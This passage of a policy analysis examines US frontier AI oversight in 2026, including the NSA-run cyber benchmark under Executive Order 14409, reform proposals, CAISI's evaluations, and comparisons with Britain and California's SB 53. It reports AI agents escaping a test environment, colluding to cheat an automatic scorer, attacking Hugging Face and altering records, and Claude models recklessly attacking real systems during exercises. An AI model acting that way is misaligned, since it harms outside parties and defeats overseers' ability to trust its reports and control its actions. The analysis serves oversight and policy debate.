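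The most damaging criticism concerns the lack of standards. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. Defenders could rightly reply that hardly anyone outside government understands offensive hacking as well as the NSA does, but experts still make errors, and the Anthropic case showed how much can depend on one disputed technical report.

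Favoritism is harder to assess. The Center for American Progress imagines the administration giving the Republican National Committee early access to a model before an election while denying it to the Democrats, or delaying a competitor of a company the president's family has invested in. There is no evidence that either has happened. OpenAI got its clearance in 12 days, and Anthropic had both models back by July 1 despite its quarrel with the Pentagon. Still, Lin found that officials had used a security law to retaliate against a critic, so the concern is plausible. Because the process is secret, even an administration that treated everyone alike could not show it.

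The system may also be too weak for the danger its designers worry about. The Congressional Research Service says it will have gaps if a major developer declines to take part, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that gathering sensitive details about many models in federal systems would create an attractive target for thieves. Informal pressure works best on large companies that sell to the government and have a lot to lose, and it would have much less effect on a reckless developer with no federal contracts.

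Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) adds the economic objection that limits on releases could slow American innovation and help Chinese competitors. Twelve days is a short delay, so not knowing whether the next one will last a week or six months probably does more harm.

### The remedies on offer

| Proposal | Main change | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Federation of American Scientists' plan | Outside assessors for the benchmark; published criteria for trusted partners | Published in October 2026; needs no new statute |
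| AI Civil Rights Act (H.R. 6356) | Mandatory evaluation of certain models before deployment | Bill in the House |
| Great American AI Act | Transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models | Discussion draft in July 2026 |
| Frontier Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Early attempts at rules for frontier models and at limits on government restrictions | Introduced by August 2026 |
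| Wording in a defense bill | No supply chain designation of a domestic company for declining contract terms | Pending in July 2026 |

The Federation of American Scientists proposes keeping the order but fixing two parts of it. The Defense Department would appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, as outside assessors of the benchmark. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would publish criteria for trusted partners that are based on what an organization does. Cleared agencies would still make the final decisions.

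The published criteria would help a great deal, because they would make it much harder for officials to give early access to a political ally. The assessors would help less. They do not depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the Defense Department, which the NSA is part of. They could catch a technical mistake, but a company in a dispute with the Pentagon would have good reason to doubt their independence. Neither change would give a developer a right to appeal or stop officials from threatening an export order.

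Only Congress can fix those problems properly. The Center for American Progress wants a law that lets the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and perhaps a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. These safeguards would apply whatever legal power the president used. If the law covered only the voluntary framework, officials could avoid court review by going back to export letters.

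Such a law would turn an informal licence into an official one. If companies are going to wait for permission anyway, they are better off with a deadline, a written reason and recourse to a court, though people who oppose any approval of AI models before release would see the law as a defeat. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that a government benchmark able to detect a dangerous model would give a mandatory system what it needs to work, and a sturdier foundation than Biden's 2023 order. That would be true only for hacking, the one ability the benchmark measures.

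The AI Civil Rights Act is mainly about discrimination, so it would do little about a model that is good at hacking. The Great American AI Act comes closer to a general testing law, but it was still a draft in July. The narrowest proposal is the wording in the defense bill, which *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War* (2026) describes. It would protect a company that rejects the Pentagon's terms, but not one that refuses a request to delay a launch.

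None of these proposals appears to have become law, and the prospects are poor. Trump opposes AI legislation, and Duball described Congress as deadlocked at the end of September. The administration could improve matters without Congress by publishing the framework and keeping only the benchmark secret.

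## Whether the legal basis decided which risks came first

The review process that President Donald Trump set up in June 2026 selects AI models by a single danger, their skill at hacking. No comparable federal process looks for models that discriminate, mislead consumers or escape human control. One explanation is that presidents kept using security laws to oversee AI, and that this choice of law settled which dangers officials worked on. The argument has four steps:

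1. Security law reaches only harms to security.
2. Officials who relied on it therefore wrote duties about those harms.
3. The agencies that held the powers knew those harms best and concentrated on them.
4. Other risks therefore got less attention than they would have under a different law.

Testing whether the legal basis decided which risks came first would require knowing which risks Joe Biden and Donald Trump would have listed under other laws. If they would have listed the same dangers under any law, their choice of law explains very little. Since that can't be observed, the best available comparisons are with federal texts that have different legal backing and with governments that regulated or tested AI without using security law.

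### How far security law reaches

Security law can reach some harms that are not security harms. The Defense Production Act (DPA), the basis of Biden's 2023 reporting duty, covers critical infrastructure, including systems that protect public health. A government lawyer could have defended asking developers about dangerous medical advice, because hospitals use their models. Asking about biased ranking of job applicants would have been much harder to defend. An official might have argued that biased software deprives weapons makers of good engineers, but a judge would probably have seen that as a pretext.

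The other laws are narrower. IEEPA, the emergency powers act, applies only to foreign threats, and export law applies only to exports, so neither is much use against an American landlord's tenant-screening program. These limits gave cautious officials a reason to ask about weapons first, even where the law did not strictly forbid other questions.

### What Biden made binding

The 2023 order fits the argument well in one respect. Biden required developers to report on their training, security and tests for dangers such as biological weapons, and those that willfully refused risked a fine or prison. On civil rights and labor, he mostly asked agencies to issue guidance, including Labor Department advice to federal contractors on using AI in hiring and housing department guidance on tenant screening. The Labor Department was also to publish best practices for employers, but the order did not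 require employers to follow them. Yet Biden had written that his administration would not tolerate the use of AI to disadvantage people who already lacked equal opportunity.

Existing law explains much of this difference. Hiring discrimination was already illegal, whether by a manager or a program, so the guidance explained employers' existing duties. No law required a developer to tell anyone that its model could help make a pathogen, and Biden used the DPA to fill that gap.

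The president also had less control over consumer protection. Biden's order excludes independent regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), from its definition of "agency". He could give orders to the Commerce Department, but he only "encouraged" independent regulators to act, for example by considering binding AI rules for infrastructure.

Still, the security statute probably made a difference. Section 705 let Biden question every large developer about models that had not yet harmed anyone, and he had no similar power under civil rights law. The FTC can compel companies to answer questions for an industry study, but its commissioners decide whether to do so. The legal basis therefore helps explain which questions developers had to answer in 2024. But Biden did consider the other risks, and devoted one principle each to workers, civil rights and consumers.

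### Five federal texts compared

If security law narrowed the list of dangers, the texts that rest on it should be narrower than those that do not.

| Text | Cyber misuse | Biological misuse | Loss of control | Bias | Consumer harm | Force on developers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition in the 2023 order | Named | Named | Named, where the model deceives | Not named | Only as a serious risk to public health or safety | Binding reports under the DPA |
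| NSM-25, October 2024 | Named | Named | Named as "system autonomy" | Tests "as appropriate" | Guidance on harassment and impersonation | Voluntary |
| CAISI's mission, June 2025 | Named | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Voluntary |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Named | Named | Research only | Political bias | Deepfakes | No direct duty |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Named | Not named | Not named | Not named | Only crimes linked to hacking | Voluntary |

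The pattern is nearly the opposite of what one would expect from the argument. The 2023 definition is the only one of the five texts that a president enforced through a security statute, and it covers loss of control. The narrowest text is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which cites no particular statute as its authority and does not compel developers to do anything. Trump could have invited developers to submit their models for biological tests as well, because a president needs no special power to make a request.

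Five texts are a small sample, and they had different purposes. Executive Order 14409 was mainly about cybersecurity, so its omission of pathogens is less surprising than it would be in a general plan for AI, although Trump also chose the order's purpose.

Bias stayed on the list, but in a different form. In NSM-25, Biden had asked for tests for discrimination where appropriate. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) instead recommended buying models only from developers that keep them free of "top-down ideological bias", and testing Chinese models for Communist Party talking points. It also told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its guide to AI risks, though no security statute required any of these measures.

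The treatment of consumers is also hard to attribute to security law. NSM-25 told the AI Safety Institute (AISI) to advise developers on how to address the use of models to harass or impersonate people. In the Action Plan, the White House called for a review of FTC investigations begun under Biden, to make sure they did not unduly burden AI innovation. The FTC had its own consumer protection powers, and the administration wanted it to use them more sparingly.

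The Congressional Research Service sees an "apparent shift" from AI safety under Biden's order to AI security under Trump's. It gives building human values into a model as an example of safety and protecting AI from outside attack as an example of security. This describes the change in emphasis fairly, but the timing fits poorly with the argument that the legal basis decided which risks came first. The government listed a broader range of dangers while Biden was using a security statute to question developers, and it narrowed the list after Trump had stopped doing so.

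### How AISI became CAISI

On June 3, 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that AISI would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to the Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), the office would stay in NIST and remain industry's main contact for testing. It would still make voluntary agreements with developers and run unclassified tests, but would focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

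Lutnick also told CAISI to compare American systems with those of adversaries, look for backdoors and other covert behavior in foreign models, and oppose foreign regulations that the administration considered unnecessary. He did not mention autonomy or discrimination, both of which Biden had included in NSM-25.

Much of the narrowing probably came from the word "demonstrable". In 2025, a tester could show that a model had solved a hacking problem, while many warnings about loss of control still concerned future systems. The words "such as" allowed CAISI to test for other dangers but did not require it to.

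In an opinion piece, Carvao (2025) said the new name signaled a turn from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competition. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a response from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie's reading fits the office's daily work, since CAISI went on to test dozens of models, but Carvao's better fits the published list of risks.

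The announcement changed the office's priorities but not the law behind it. NSM-25 remained in force for another year, and a commerce secretary cannot repeal a president's memorandum, so the office was still formally required to build a capacity to test autonomy. It also had the same voluntary access to models as before. The announcement is the clearest evidence that officials could change the priorities without any change in their legal powers.

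CAISI's current priorities are hard to check. In November 2026, its staff were reporting to the White House, it had no permanent leader, and it had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

### What the agencies knew

The argument is more convincing about expertise. The National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the 2026 review covers, while NIST has only a consulting role and the order does not mention the health department. Specialists in computer intrusion can probably design a good test of it, but they are unlikely to suggest that a test of virology matters more.

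But Trump gave the NSA that role. In NSM-25, Biden had also given the NSA the classified cyber tests, but he assigned biology and autonomy to other offices. Expertise can keep a list of risks from changing after a president chooses who writes it, but it doesn't explain that choice.

### Elections, laboratories and Mythos

The 2024 election explains the changes of 2025 better than any statute. In his statement on CAISI, Lutnick complained that officials had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He thought his predecessors had brought too many other concerns into security work, whereas the legal argument is that security law kept those concerns out.

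The Biden and Trump administrations both gave high priority to hacking and biological weapons, which suggests that these priorities had support well beyond one party. Just Security's *Assessing the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* notes that the plan avoids the word "safety" but still calls for tests of weapons and cyber risks and for research into controlling models. The priority given to bias and consumer protection changed most with the new president.

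AI companies had made similar choices in safety frameworks that no US security statute required them to write. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, reports that every Forum member has published a framework that treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk. In such a framework, a company identifies dangerous abilities, tests its models for them, and adds safeguards when a model crosses a set threshold.

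Officials who needed the companies' models and engineers may have adopted the companies' list of risks. Or governments may have influenced the companies, since the frameworks follow commitments that companies made at a 2024 summit organized by governments. It is therefore hard to know who first put cyberattacks near the top of the list. But a shared view among experts would explain why the same dangers appear in documents with such different legal status.

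Mythos, the Anthropic model announced in April 2026, is the most obvious reason for the focus on hacking that year. The Frontier Model Forum testified in June 2026 that Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting software flaws, but that this was not a sudden jump in ability. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* cites a similar finding by Britain's AI Security Institute, that the length of the cyber tasks models can complete on their own has been doubling every few months. Officials could have seen the problem coming, but a model that could already do such work gave them a much stronger reason to act.

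Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, also attributes the administration's change of course to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic and to evidence that advanced models had got around limits set by their developers. Even if that evidence did influence the White House, Trump's order created a benchmark only for hacking. Hacking skill is easier to measure than obedience to developers' limits, and the NSA already knew how to assess hacking.

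Lutnick left autonomy out of CAISI's mission ten months before Mythos was announced, so the model cannot explain that omission. The 2026 order may also be broader than it looks. The think tank IAPS saw it as an institutional foundation for managing more capable systems. The government could also use a procedure for early access to a model to run biological tests, if a president asked for them.

### Britain and California

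Britain made much the same choice as Lutnick, but earlier and without relying on a statute like the DPA. At a security conference in Munich on February 14, 2025, Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the country's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In a letter to a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute would concentrate on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. His department would address bias through other programs, including a competition for ways to reduce discrimination.

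People disagreed about how much had changed. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start, according to Fortune (2025). But eWeek pointed out that the institute's original aim in 2023 was to "explore all the risks", including social harms. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* quotes Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, as saying he was "deeply concerned".

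The British list was still broader than CAISI's. Kyle warned that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misused them, so a government can evidently use the word "security" and still consider loss of control. He also included fraud, which covers some harm to consumers, though as crime rather than as unfair business.

Britain is not a fully independent comparison. Kyle made his announcement three days after US Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and British ministers may have wanted to please Washington. But that would be a political explanation, so it would not support the argument about American statutes.

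California offers a comparison with an ordinary law. The State of California's *California SB 53* (2025) is part of the state's business code and does not depend on any defense power. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve one of three things:

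- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- a cyberattack, or conduct that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- a model evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 covers loss of control more thoroughly than any of the five federal texts. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from models they use only internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can trigger a separate report, even if nobody has been hurt.

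The definition of catastrophic risk in California's SB 53 leaves out bias and ordinary consumer harm. The state's legislators had general lawmaking power and could have included both. They addressed companion chatbots in another 2025 law, SB 243. This suggests that lawmakers focus on mass harm when they write rules for the most powerful models and leave everyday harms to other laws. SB 53's drafters may have borrowed from the federal government, since the law uses the same computing threshold as Biden's executive order, but their legal powers didn't require them to.

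The two comparisons weaken the claim that bias would have ranked much higher if presidents had used a different law. Bias probably would have ranked much higher under a civil rights statute, but a government that chose such a statute would already have decided to put discrimination first.

### What the 2026 break-ins showed about cyber benchmarks

On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, as Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) recounts. The models had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The White House was soon monitoring the incident, according to Revell's *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment* (2026).

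*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) describes what the research organizations METR and Redwood Research found when they investigated the models' behavior. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to work separately used an unauthorized message board to help each other cheat on a test. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it.

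The test measured hacking ability. Within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat, and some later tried to alter records of what they had done. A government official who saw only the scores could have learned that the models were skilled hackers without learning that they were ignoring the rules. The scores also might not have measured skill reliably.

A cyber benchmark captures part of the problem, because a model that cannot hack cannot break into a well-defended company. But it only measures what a model can do when asked, and Anthropic's incidents show that this can differ greatly from what a model will do without being asked.

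Anthropic has disclosed four cases, between January and July 2026, in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking exercises. The instructions said Claude had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected. Anthropic later concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in ways that favored continuing the task. It found no attempt to hide what they had done.

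The models behaved quite differently from one another:

- **Claude Mythos 5** ignored strong signs that it was on the real internet. When researchers reran parts of the episode with clearer signs, it usually still went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.
- **An internal research model** with roughly the same abilities stopped once it realized that its target was real. Reruns suggest that this was partly luck, since it usually continued.
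- **Claude Opus 4.7** knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It was much less likely to attack when researchers added clues that nobody had authorized it.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5.1 is at least as good at hacking as Mythos 5, it would look at least as dangerous on a cyber benchmark, even though it misbehaved less than half as often. Anthropic warns that the results may not carry over to real situations, so the exact rates matter less than the distinction between how well a model can hack and how it behaves.

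The fourth case, in January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic did not announce Mythos until months later, so a threshold designed to catch models with Mythos's abilities might not have covered the Opus version.

Adding loss of control to the government's list would not have guaranteed a warning. Anthropic already looked for misaligned behavior before releasing a model, and its audits did not reveal how serious the problem was. It had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the target was real. But Anthropic's filters on Claude Fable 5, which were meant to stop cyberattacks, would have blocked the three main incidents, so a measure meant for human criminals can also limit the damage from a model that acts on its own.

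A cyber test can reveal misconduct if testers review what the model did as well as its score. On August 4, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during one of the institute's cyber tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access. The NSA could also review what models do during tests, but it does not have to if a benchmark is used only to decide whether a model is skilled enough to be "covered".

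The OpenAI case also exposed a timing problem. An unreleased internal model did most of the hacking, and the investigators attribute only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol. Trump's order provides for government access only in the weeks before a planned release. A developer can ask earlier whether a model qualifies but is not required to.

The pro-Trump America First Policy Institute's *Under the Radar* calls this the "undisclosed-models loophole". It estimates that in early 2026 companies' internal models were about two months ahead of their public ones. It argues that the government should learn of a model as soon as the model matches or exceeds the company's best. Although written for the liberal Brennan Center, a frequent critic of government surveillance powers, *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) likewise argues that safeguards must cover risky uses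 out of public view.

Biden's revoked reporting duty would have gone further than the 2026 order here, although it rested on a defense statute. It covered the training of large models whether or not a company planned to release them, so OpenAI would probably have had to report its internal model if the model was large enough. Officials might still have missed the misconduct, because companies had to report safety test results, and the agents were cheating on a test of skill.

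SB 53 might have required OpenAI to report the incident to California within 15 days. The agents' attempts to alter records and trick the scorer could count as deceiving a developer to escape its monitoring, but the state would also have to show that these attempts materially increased catastrophic risk. Anthropic's cases fit the law less well because nobody was hurt, the damage was far below $1 billion, and the models did not try to conceal their actions. Even a law that explicitly covers loss of control can therefore fail to apply when a model openly does something reckless.

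In *Out of Bounds*, a CSIS commentary, Mehta (2026) sees deep flaws in both the security of AI laboratories and government oversight of them. METR has proposed a remedy that doesn't depend on predicting the next failure. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones, ideally with independent researchers, to find out what drove the model's behavior and how training produced it. The president could probably use section 705 of the DPA to demand those logs, since a model that breaks into companies without instructions threatens infrastructure whatever caused the behavior.

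## Whether the legal basis decided which research came first

METR wanted companies to find out how training had produced misconduct like that of the models that attacked Hugging Face. This is a question for oversight, but also for alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. One argument about US policy is that a government that oversees AI through security law focuses its limited attention on hackers and foreign rivals, so alignment gets only the attention that remains.

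Security law could affect which research comes first through what presidents tell agencies to study, how much money Congress gives them for it, and what secrecy rules let outside researchers see. A president needs no special statute to give his own agencies these instructions, and neither the reporting power in the Defense Production Act (DPA) nor export control law pays for research. Secrecy has the closest connection to the security laws, since section 705 of the DPA has its own confidentiality rule.

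### What agencies were told to study

Four documents since 2024 have set out what the government wanted from AI research. Several name interpretability, which means working out what happens inside a model and why it produces a given output. Adversarial robustness is a system's ability to keep working properly when someone tries to trick it.

| Document | Research named | Main purpose given | Money |
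|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25, October 2024 | Safety and trustworthiness; security, robustness and reliability | Better basic understanding of AI safety | None added |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | Interpretability, control and adversarial robustness | AI predictable enough for defense and other life-or-death uses | None attached |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2, 2026 | Tools that detect software vulnerabilities | Cyber defense | Existing grant programs, if they had any to spare |
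| NSPM-11, June 5, 2026 | Reliability, robustness, steerability and controllability | Meeting mission requirements, including constitutional protections | Whatever Congress appropriates |

President Joe Biden's instruction was the broadest. In NSM-25, he told eight agencies, including the Defense Department, the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the National Security Agency (NSA), to prioritize research on safety and trustworthiness. The White House's examples included interpretability, formal methods (using mathematics to prove that a program behaves as specified), civil liberties and the labelling of synthetic media. But the agencies were to do this only "as appropriate", and Biden set no deadline for it, although he set deadlines for most of the testing tasks.

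The Action Plan recommended a program led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's long-range research office. Breaking Defense reported that the plan justified the program by saying that engineers often can't tell why a model produced a particular output, which makes advanced AI hard to use in defense. Joe O'Brien, a researcher at the think tank IAPS, welcomed the plan's research priorities but wanted the government to add subjects that industry neglects, such as interactions among multiple agents. A year later, OpenAI's agents colluded to cheat on a test, which showed why research on such interactions mattered.

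Executive Order 14409 is much narrower. The White House gave the budget director 30 days to determine whether any federal grant program had money for applicants developing AI that detects vulnerabilities, but the order did not create a grant. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for the clearinghouse on software flaws that the order required it to set up.

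Three days later, President Donald Trump told agencies in NSPM-11 to prioritize technologies that make AI steerable and controllable. The White House defined steerability as the ability to "shape the internal behavior of a system" so that it pursues given objectives. This is close to a definition of alignment, though Trump did not use that word.

Three of the four documents asked for research that bears directly on alignment. The subjects that disappeared after Biden left office were civil liberties and synthetic media. Biden had included both in a national security memorandum, so a security document can evidently cover social harms if the president wants it to.

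The recommendation for DARPA led to a real program. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), a guide for university teams published that June, sets out research problems for a partnership with the NSF and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing office. Its section on control reads in places like an alignment syllabus:

- **Misspecified goals.** A training objective may fail to capture what people want. A model may also learn behavior that works in training and then fails badly in a new situation.
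- **Containment.** The guide asks for secure environments built on the assumption that an agent may be untrustworthy, because the goals it has learned may differ from its operator's.
- **Honest tests.** Capable agents can recognize a test and game it, so the guide asks for evaluations that predict how they will behave in real use.

The program's purpose still affects the work. DARPA wants models that follow the operator's intent, and in a military setting the operator is a commander. Methods for making a model obey are useful to almost everyone, but they don't determine whom it should obey or when it should refuse, which are also alignment questions. DARPA also says it wants to complement commercial research by funding problems with no immediate payoff for companies, which is a good reason for public funding whatever one thinks of the military purpose.

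### The new terms for research partners

AISI, CAISI's predecessor, also worked through a consortium of universities, companies and nonprofit groups. In early 2025 NIST, its parent agency, sent consortium members a revised cooperative research agreement. According to a Wired report that March, NIST had removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of members. It asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias", and it no longer asked for tools to trace or label synthetic content.

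It is hard to blame security law for this change. NSM-25 was still in force and directed the Commerce Department to prioritize research on AI safety, while the department's own standards agency was deleting the term "AI safety" from its agreements. The opposition to safety research in this case came from the new administration's politics.

### Money and staff

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, according to ABC News. The American figure has hardly changed since March 2024, when Congress first provided up to $10 million for AISI. Biden asked for about $48 million for the 2025 fiscal year and did not get it.

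Staffing has also been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The office has since changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump's preferred term for AI. In October the administration was planning to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had already invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the office.

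Critics told ABC News that the White House might alter or mute the office's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the office more money. Both could be right, but neither outcome depends on whether the office's work rests on a security statute.

The federal government supported this research through two other programs before it began using security law to oversee AI. In 2019, DARPA announced GARD, a program on defending AI against deception. In January 2023, nine months before Biden's order, the NSF announced a $20 million program on safe learning systems, partly funded by the foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The NSF runs on ordinary science funding. Federal reports on AI research spending do not list alignment as a separate category, so there is no yearly figure to compare before and after October 2023.

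The claim that security law diverted money requires evidence that agencies spent less on alignment than they would have otherwise, and a flat budget at one small office does not provide that. Just Security's analysis of the Action Plan suggests a simpler explanation for weak funding. It found the administration's hostility to science funding and universities hard to reconcile with the plan's emphasis on AI research. It also noted that federal job cuts had often fallen on recently hired staff, who tend to be younger and more technically skilled.

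### What CAISI published

CAISI's published evaluations are the best public evidence of how the office uses its money. These are the ones that had clearly stated subjects between its renaming in June 2025 and the end of July 2026:

| Tested or published | Model | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | Performance, cost, security, censorship, adoption |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Hacking, software, science, mathematics |
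| April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability, hacking, safeguards and security |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Hacking |

All five concern Chinese models. NIST later added an entry on GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, released in August. With the three joint tests of American models from 2024, and without GLM-5.3, there are eight evaluations, of which five (63%) concern foreign models. At least six of the eight measured skills that criminals or hostile states could misuse, mainly hacking. At least one, on the DeepSeek models, tested the security of agents. None was mainly about alignment.

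In September 2025, CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. On software and hacking tasks, the best American model solved over 20% more than the best DeepSeek model. The gap in security was much wider. In an agent hijacking test, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads during a task, such as an email. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents running on the leading American models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

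The hijacking result is relevant to alignment because a hijacked agent no longer does what its user wants. But the attacker supplies the bad goal, so the test does not measure whether a model would adopt one on its own. CAISI also compared prices and downloads, and reported that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Those findings are more useful for following competition with China than for studying how models form goals.

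CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, between its release on July 16, 2026 and the planned publication of its weights by July 27. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only hacking. In the main exercise, a model had to attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, ending with the theft of data. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. Because the later steps are harder, Kimi K3 achieved less than 60% of what the American models did.

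The gap between the models was wider on a second set of 41 tasks. Kimi K3 never achieved a full exploit, which means making the target run any code the attacker chooses, while the leading American models did so on 20 tasks, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended companies by itself if someone gave it initial access and told it to attack. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

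The Kimi K3 test was urgent because Moonshot was about to publish the weights. CAISI's other comparisons also give officials a rough idea of how long an American lead lasts. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in overall ability, and a four-month-old Anthropic model in hacking ability. CAISI put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

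However, the published list probably exaggerates CAISI's interest in China. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and only about half a dozen were public. Anyone can download the weights of most of these Chinese models and publish what they find. American companies lend CAISI unreleased models under confidential agreements, so the results of those tests are much more likely to stay private. The unpublished tests may include work on deception or autonomy, or they may be nearly all about hacking and biology.

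CAISI also publishes guidance and research, some of which is closer to alignment. One post discusses AI models that cheat on agent evaluations. A more recent document covers how to prepare for and respond to incidents during training and evaluation, which is when OpenAI's and Anthropic's models broke into outside systems. Another draft, on measuring how much AI helps people carry out a task, is open for comment until February 22, 2027. ABC News reported in November that the office had stopped publishing its research, so the halt was either partial or temporary. The mission statement in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* still does not mention loss of control.

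### What outside researchers could see

To replicate a test of an AI model, a researcher needs the same version of the model, the test questions, the software that connected the model to its tools, and the scoring rules. The confidential DPA reports gave the public none of these, so nobody outside the government could compare two companies' tests for biological weapons risks or see whether a worrying result had recurred in a later model.

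Section 705 restricts officials, though, not the companies that send in the reports. A developer could publish the same results at any time, and the leading developers already released long safety documents with their models. The public lost only the information that a company had given the government but would not have published voluntarily, which was probably the most interesting part.

The classified benchmark under Executive Order 14409 is harder for outsiders to check because its questions and pass mark are secret. The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a researcher or critic can see them only if officials choose to share them.

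The conflicting scores published for OpenAI's o1 in 2024 show why the Federation of American Scientists wants outside assessors. Any reader could find the discrepancy by comparing two public documents. A similar mistake by the NSA on a secret test could put a model on the wrong side of the threshold, and the company might never learn why.

Secrecy does allow the government to run some tests better. Under NSM-25, the Energy Department was to test models using secret data on nuclear weapons, both as developers supplied them and after modifications that might make them more dangerous. The Department of Homeland Security was to help testers interpret results on chemical and biological weapons using information about real threats. Outside researchers mostly rely on public substitutes, such as multiple-choice questions about laboratory work. A high score on those does not show whether the model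 can help with the step at which past weapons makers failed. Someone with access to intelligence on failed attempts may know which step that is.

Little of this applies to alignment research. A researcher can use harmless tasks, such as a coding exercise with a flawed scoring program, to study whether a model deceives its developer, and needs no knowledge of nerve agents. There is some reason to withhold the details of a test, since developers could train models to pass it, but much less reason to withhold the findings. The main obstacle for alignment researchers is usually that companies keep their models' weights and training methods private, which they would do even without the DPA.

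CAISI may be able to reduce that conflict through its research agreement with OpenMined, a nonprofit that develops software for analyzing data without revealing it. In principle, such software could let a tester run secret questions on a company's private model without either side seeing what the other wants to protect. This would remove one excuse for not testing, though the public still could not check the result.

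### Whether security crowded out alignment

The argument that security testing crowds out other research rests mainly on CAISI. The office has little money and few staff, so engineers who are testing a Chinese model's hacking skills can't study deception at the same time. Executive Order 14409 then gave the government a benchmark only for hacking. Tests can also influence research elsewhere, because developers have a reason to work on whatever the government measures. If this continued for several years, the United States could become very good at measuring dangerous skills but remain poor at predicting what a model will do with them.

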